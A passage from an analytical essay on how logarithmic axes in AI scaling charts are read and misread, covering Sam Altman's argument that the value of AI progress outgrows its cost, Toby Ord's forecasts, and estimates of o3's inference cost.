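### The defence from convention

Developers can reply that logarithmic axes are normal where the data span several factors of ten. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) call them "a standard solution" for such data. In their experiment, people had to spot the odd one out among several exponential curves, and linear and logarithmic scales each had a slight advantage for some curves. Menge and colleagues found at least one logarithmic axis in 22% of the papers that the journal *Ecology* published in 2015.

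The December chart for o3 illustrates why developers use logarithmic axes. Its costs ran from under a dollar to thousands of dollars per puzzle. On a linear axis 20 centimetres wide, all three o1 points in the January estimates would lie within a tenth of a millimetre of the left edge.

Ord accepts that such charts are sometimes necessary but calls them rare in science and technology. But they are common in pharmacology, where researchers plot drug response against the logarithm of the dose. The usual curve for such data has the same form as the S-curve Khatri and colleagues fitted to training compute. The choice of axis alone is therefore poor evidence that a developer wanted to flatter its results.

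One commenter on Ord's essay argued that Moore's law has a hidden logarithmic axis of its own. Chips became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and production grew exponentially, so the steady progress over time also depended on exponentially growing inputs. The reply was that this relation is still a power law, which is more favourable than a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis.

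The defence that logarithmic axes are conventional is weaker for the o1 panels, because it assumes that readers can see the scale. Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales*, a commentary on a different chart, argues that labels in powers of ten along the bottom make a logarithmic scale obvious. OpenAI's panels had no such labels. Perceptual Edge's *Logarithmic Confusion* would restrict logarithmic scales to audiences "trained to think in logarithms", which would rule them out of a public product announcement even if the panels had included those labels.

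The ecologists' results are also a reason not to assume that specialists read these charts correctly. So is the research cited in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, in which third- and fourth-year engineering students had significant difficulty with logarithmic plots. Menge reports that understanding did not vary with age or career stage and was unrelated to respondents' confidence with logarithms. A journal rejected an early version of his team's paper partly because a referee misread its axes as running from 10^1 to 10^100 metres, when the real range was 1 to 100 metres. Machine-learning researchers may do better because they see logarithmic axes constantly, but that is still a guess.

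### Altman's argument about value

In a February 2025 blog post, "Three Observations", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He argued that this was no reason to stop investing, because the value of each further step grows faster than its cost.

The slope determines how fast the value would have to grow. The invented model has a slope of 30, so each ten-point step costs 2.15 times as much as the one before. If the first step costs $1 and is worth $2, the second costs $2.15, which is more than the first was worth.

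| Ten-point step | Cost of the step | Value if every step is worth the same | Value if it grows 1.5 times per step | Value if it triples per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Second | $2.15 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Third | $4.64 | $2.00 | $4.50 | $18.00 |
| Fourth | $10.00 | $2.00 | $6.75 | $54.00 |

If all steps are worth the same, only the first is worth buying. If the value grows by half with each step, the second is also worth buying, but the third loses money. While the line stays straight, the buyer can go on indefinitely only if each step is worth more than 2.15 times the one before. With a slope of 10, the value would have to grow more than tenfold for every ten points.

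Comparing value directly with resources removes the logarithm. Altman's claim then means that doubling the resources eventually more than doubles the value. That could be true, but a chart of scores against compute can't establish it, because neither axis shows value.

In February 2026, a reader put a similar argument to Ord in an online discussion of his articles. OpenAI had described a cycle in which more compute leads to better models, wider use and more revenue, which pays for more compute. The reader took this to mean that value rises exponentially along with costs, so the spending remains worthwhile. METR's time horizons seem to suggest the opposite if human wages are constant, because a task that takes a person twice as long is then worth exactly twice as much, while the compute to do it costs more than twice as much. The reader thought a constant wage was too simple an assumption,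 and asked whether there was any evidence on how value changes with capability.

At a constant wage, a two-hour task is worth 2.7 times as much as a 45-minute one, but by Ord's figures for GPT-5 it costs about 25 times as much. To give the same return, the longer task would have to be worth about nine times as much per hour of human work. Some long tasks may well be, because a half-finished proof or a program that almost works can be worth very little. But a ninefold premium seems implausible for ordinary work that a company could divide among several people. So Altman's argument is plausible for some problems but doubtful as a general rule, unless falling prices make up the difference.

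In his replies, Ord said that scaling would continue to matter but perhaps only half as much as before. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and a clearer one from 2027. He thought reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as a model's initial training, and then perhaps tenfold again. He also wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept lengthening, partly because of higher spending on test-time compute. Continued gains in 2026 on a measure that ignores cost therefore fit both his view and Altman's. Distinguishing the two views would require measuring the value of the work that models complete as their budgets grow.

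### Readers who took the high cost as lasting

Some readers who understood the axis made the opposite mistake and gave the cost too much weight. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* used the o3 preview's cost of $3,000 per puzzle and expected frontier models to cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had thought. It argued that if the first human-level systems were that expensive, nobody could quickly run huge numbers of copies, and terrorists who stole a model could hardly afford to use it. But it also noted that the cost of running models was falling about tenfold a year. At that rate a thousandfold gap closes in three years, and for the preview's ARC-AGI-1 score it closed in little more than one. Using the $3,000 figure also made the gap look larger, because the preview's low setting cost far less and scored only 12 points lower.

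In a comment on the post, the writer Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. A developer can use a compute-heavy search to find good solutions, train the next model on them, and then get similar results without the search. He agreed that with a fixed model, more search at answer time "asymptotes hard", meaning it soon stops helping, but he did not expect this to limit progress from one model to the next.

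After his January essay, many people told Ord that the high cost didn't matter because prices would soon come down. In April 2025, he answered that he had checked and "the price has gone *up* by 10x." He was relying on ARC Prize's March estimate, which it later dropped. His critics were right to expect prices to fall quickly in this case.

A correct reading of the curve can still give a poor forecast. In its first analysis of o1, ARC Prize estimated that beating ARC-AGI by brute-force search would take more than 100 million candidate programs per puzzle, which was impractical. Three months later, the o3 preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle. o3 was a much better model, so its result doesn't contradict the estimate for brute force. But the compute an old method needed to reach a score was a bad guide to what the next model would need.

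Ord was more careful about how prices change over time in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He imagined a human-level system that people expect to cost $1 an hour but that costs $10,000 because it relies on long thinking. He thought the rate of price decline would determine how soon society felt the system's effects, and did not claim that it would "stay expensive forever". Estimates of that rate differ so much that a fall from $10,000 to $1 would take about 3.6 years at Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold yearly decline, 6.6 years at the fourfold decline Ord assumed, and 18 years at the rate in Zhu's index of the whole market.
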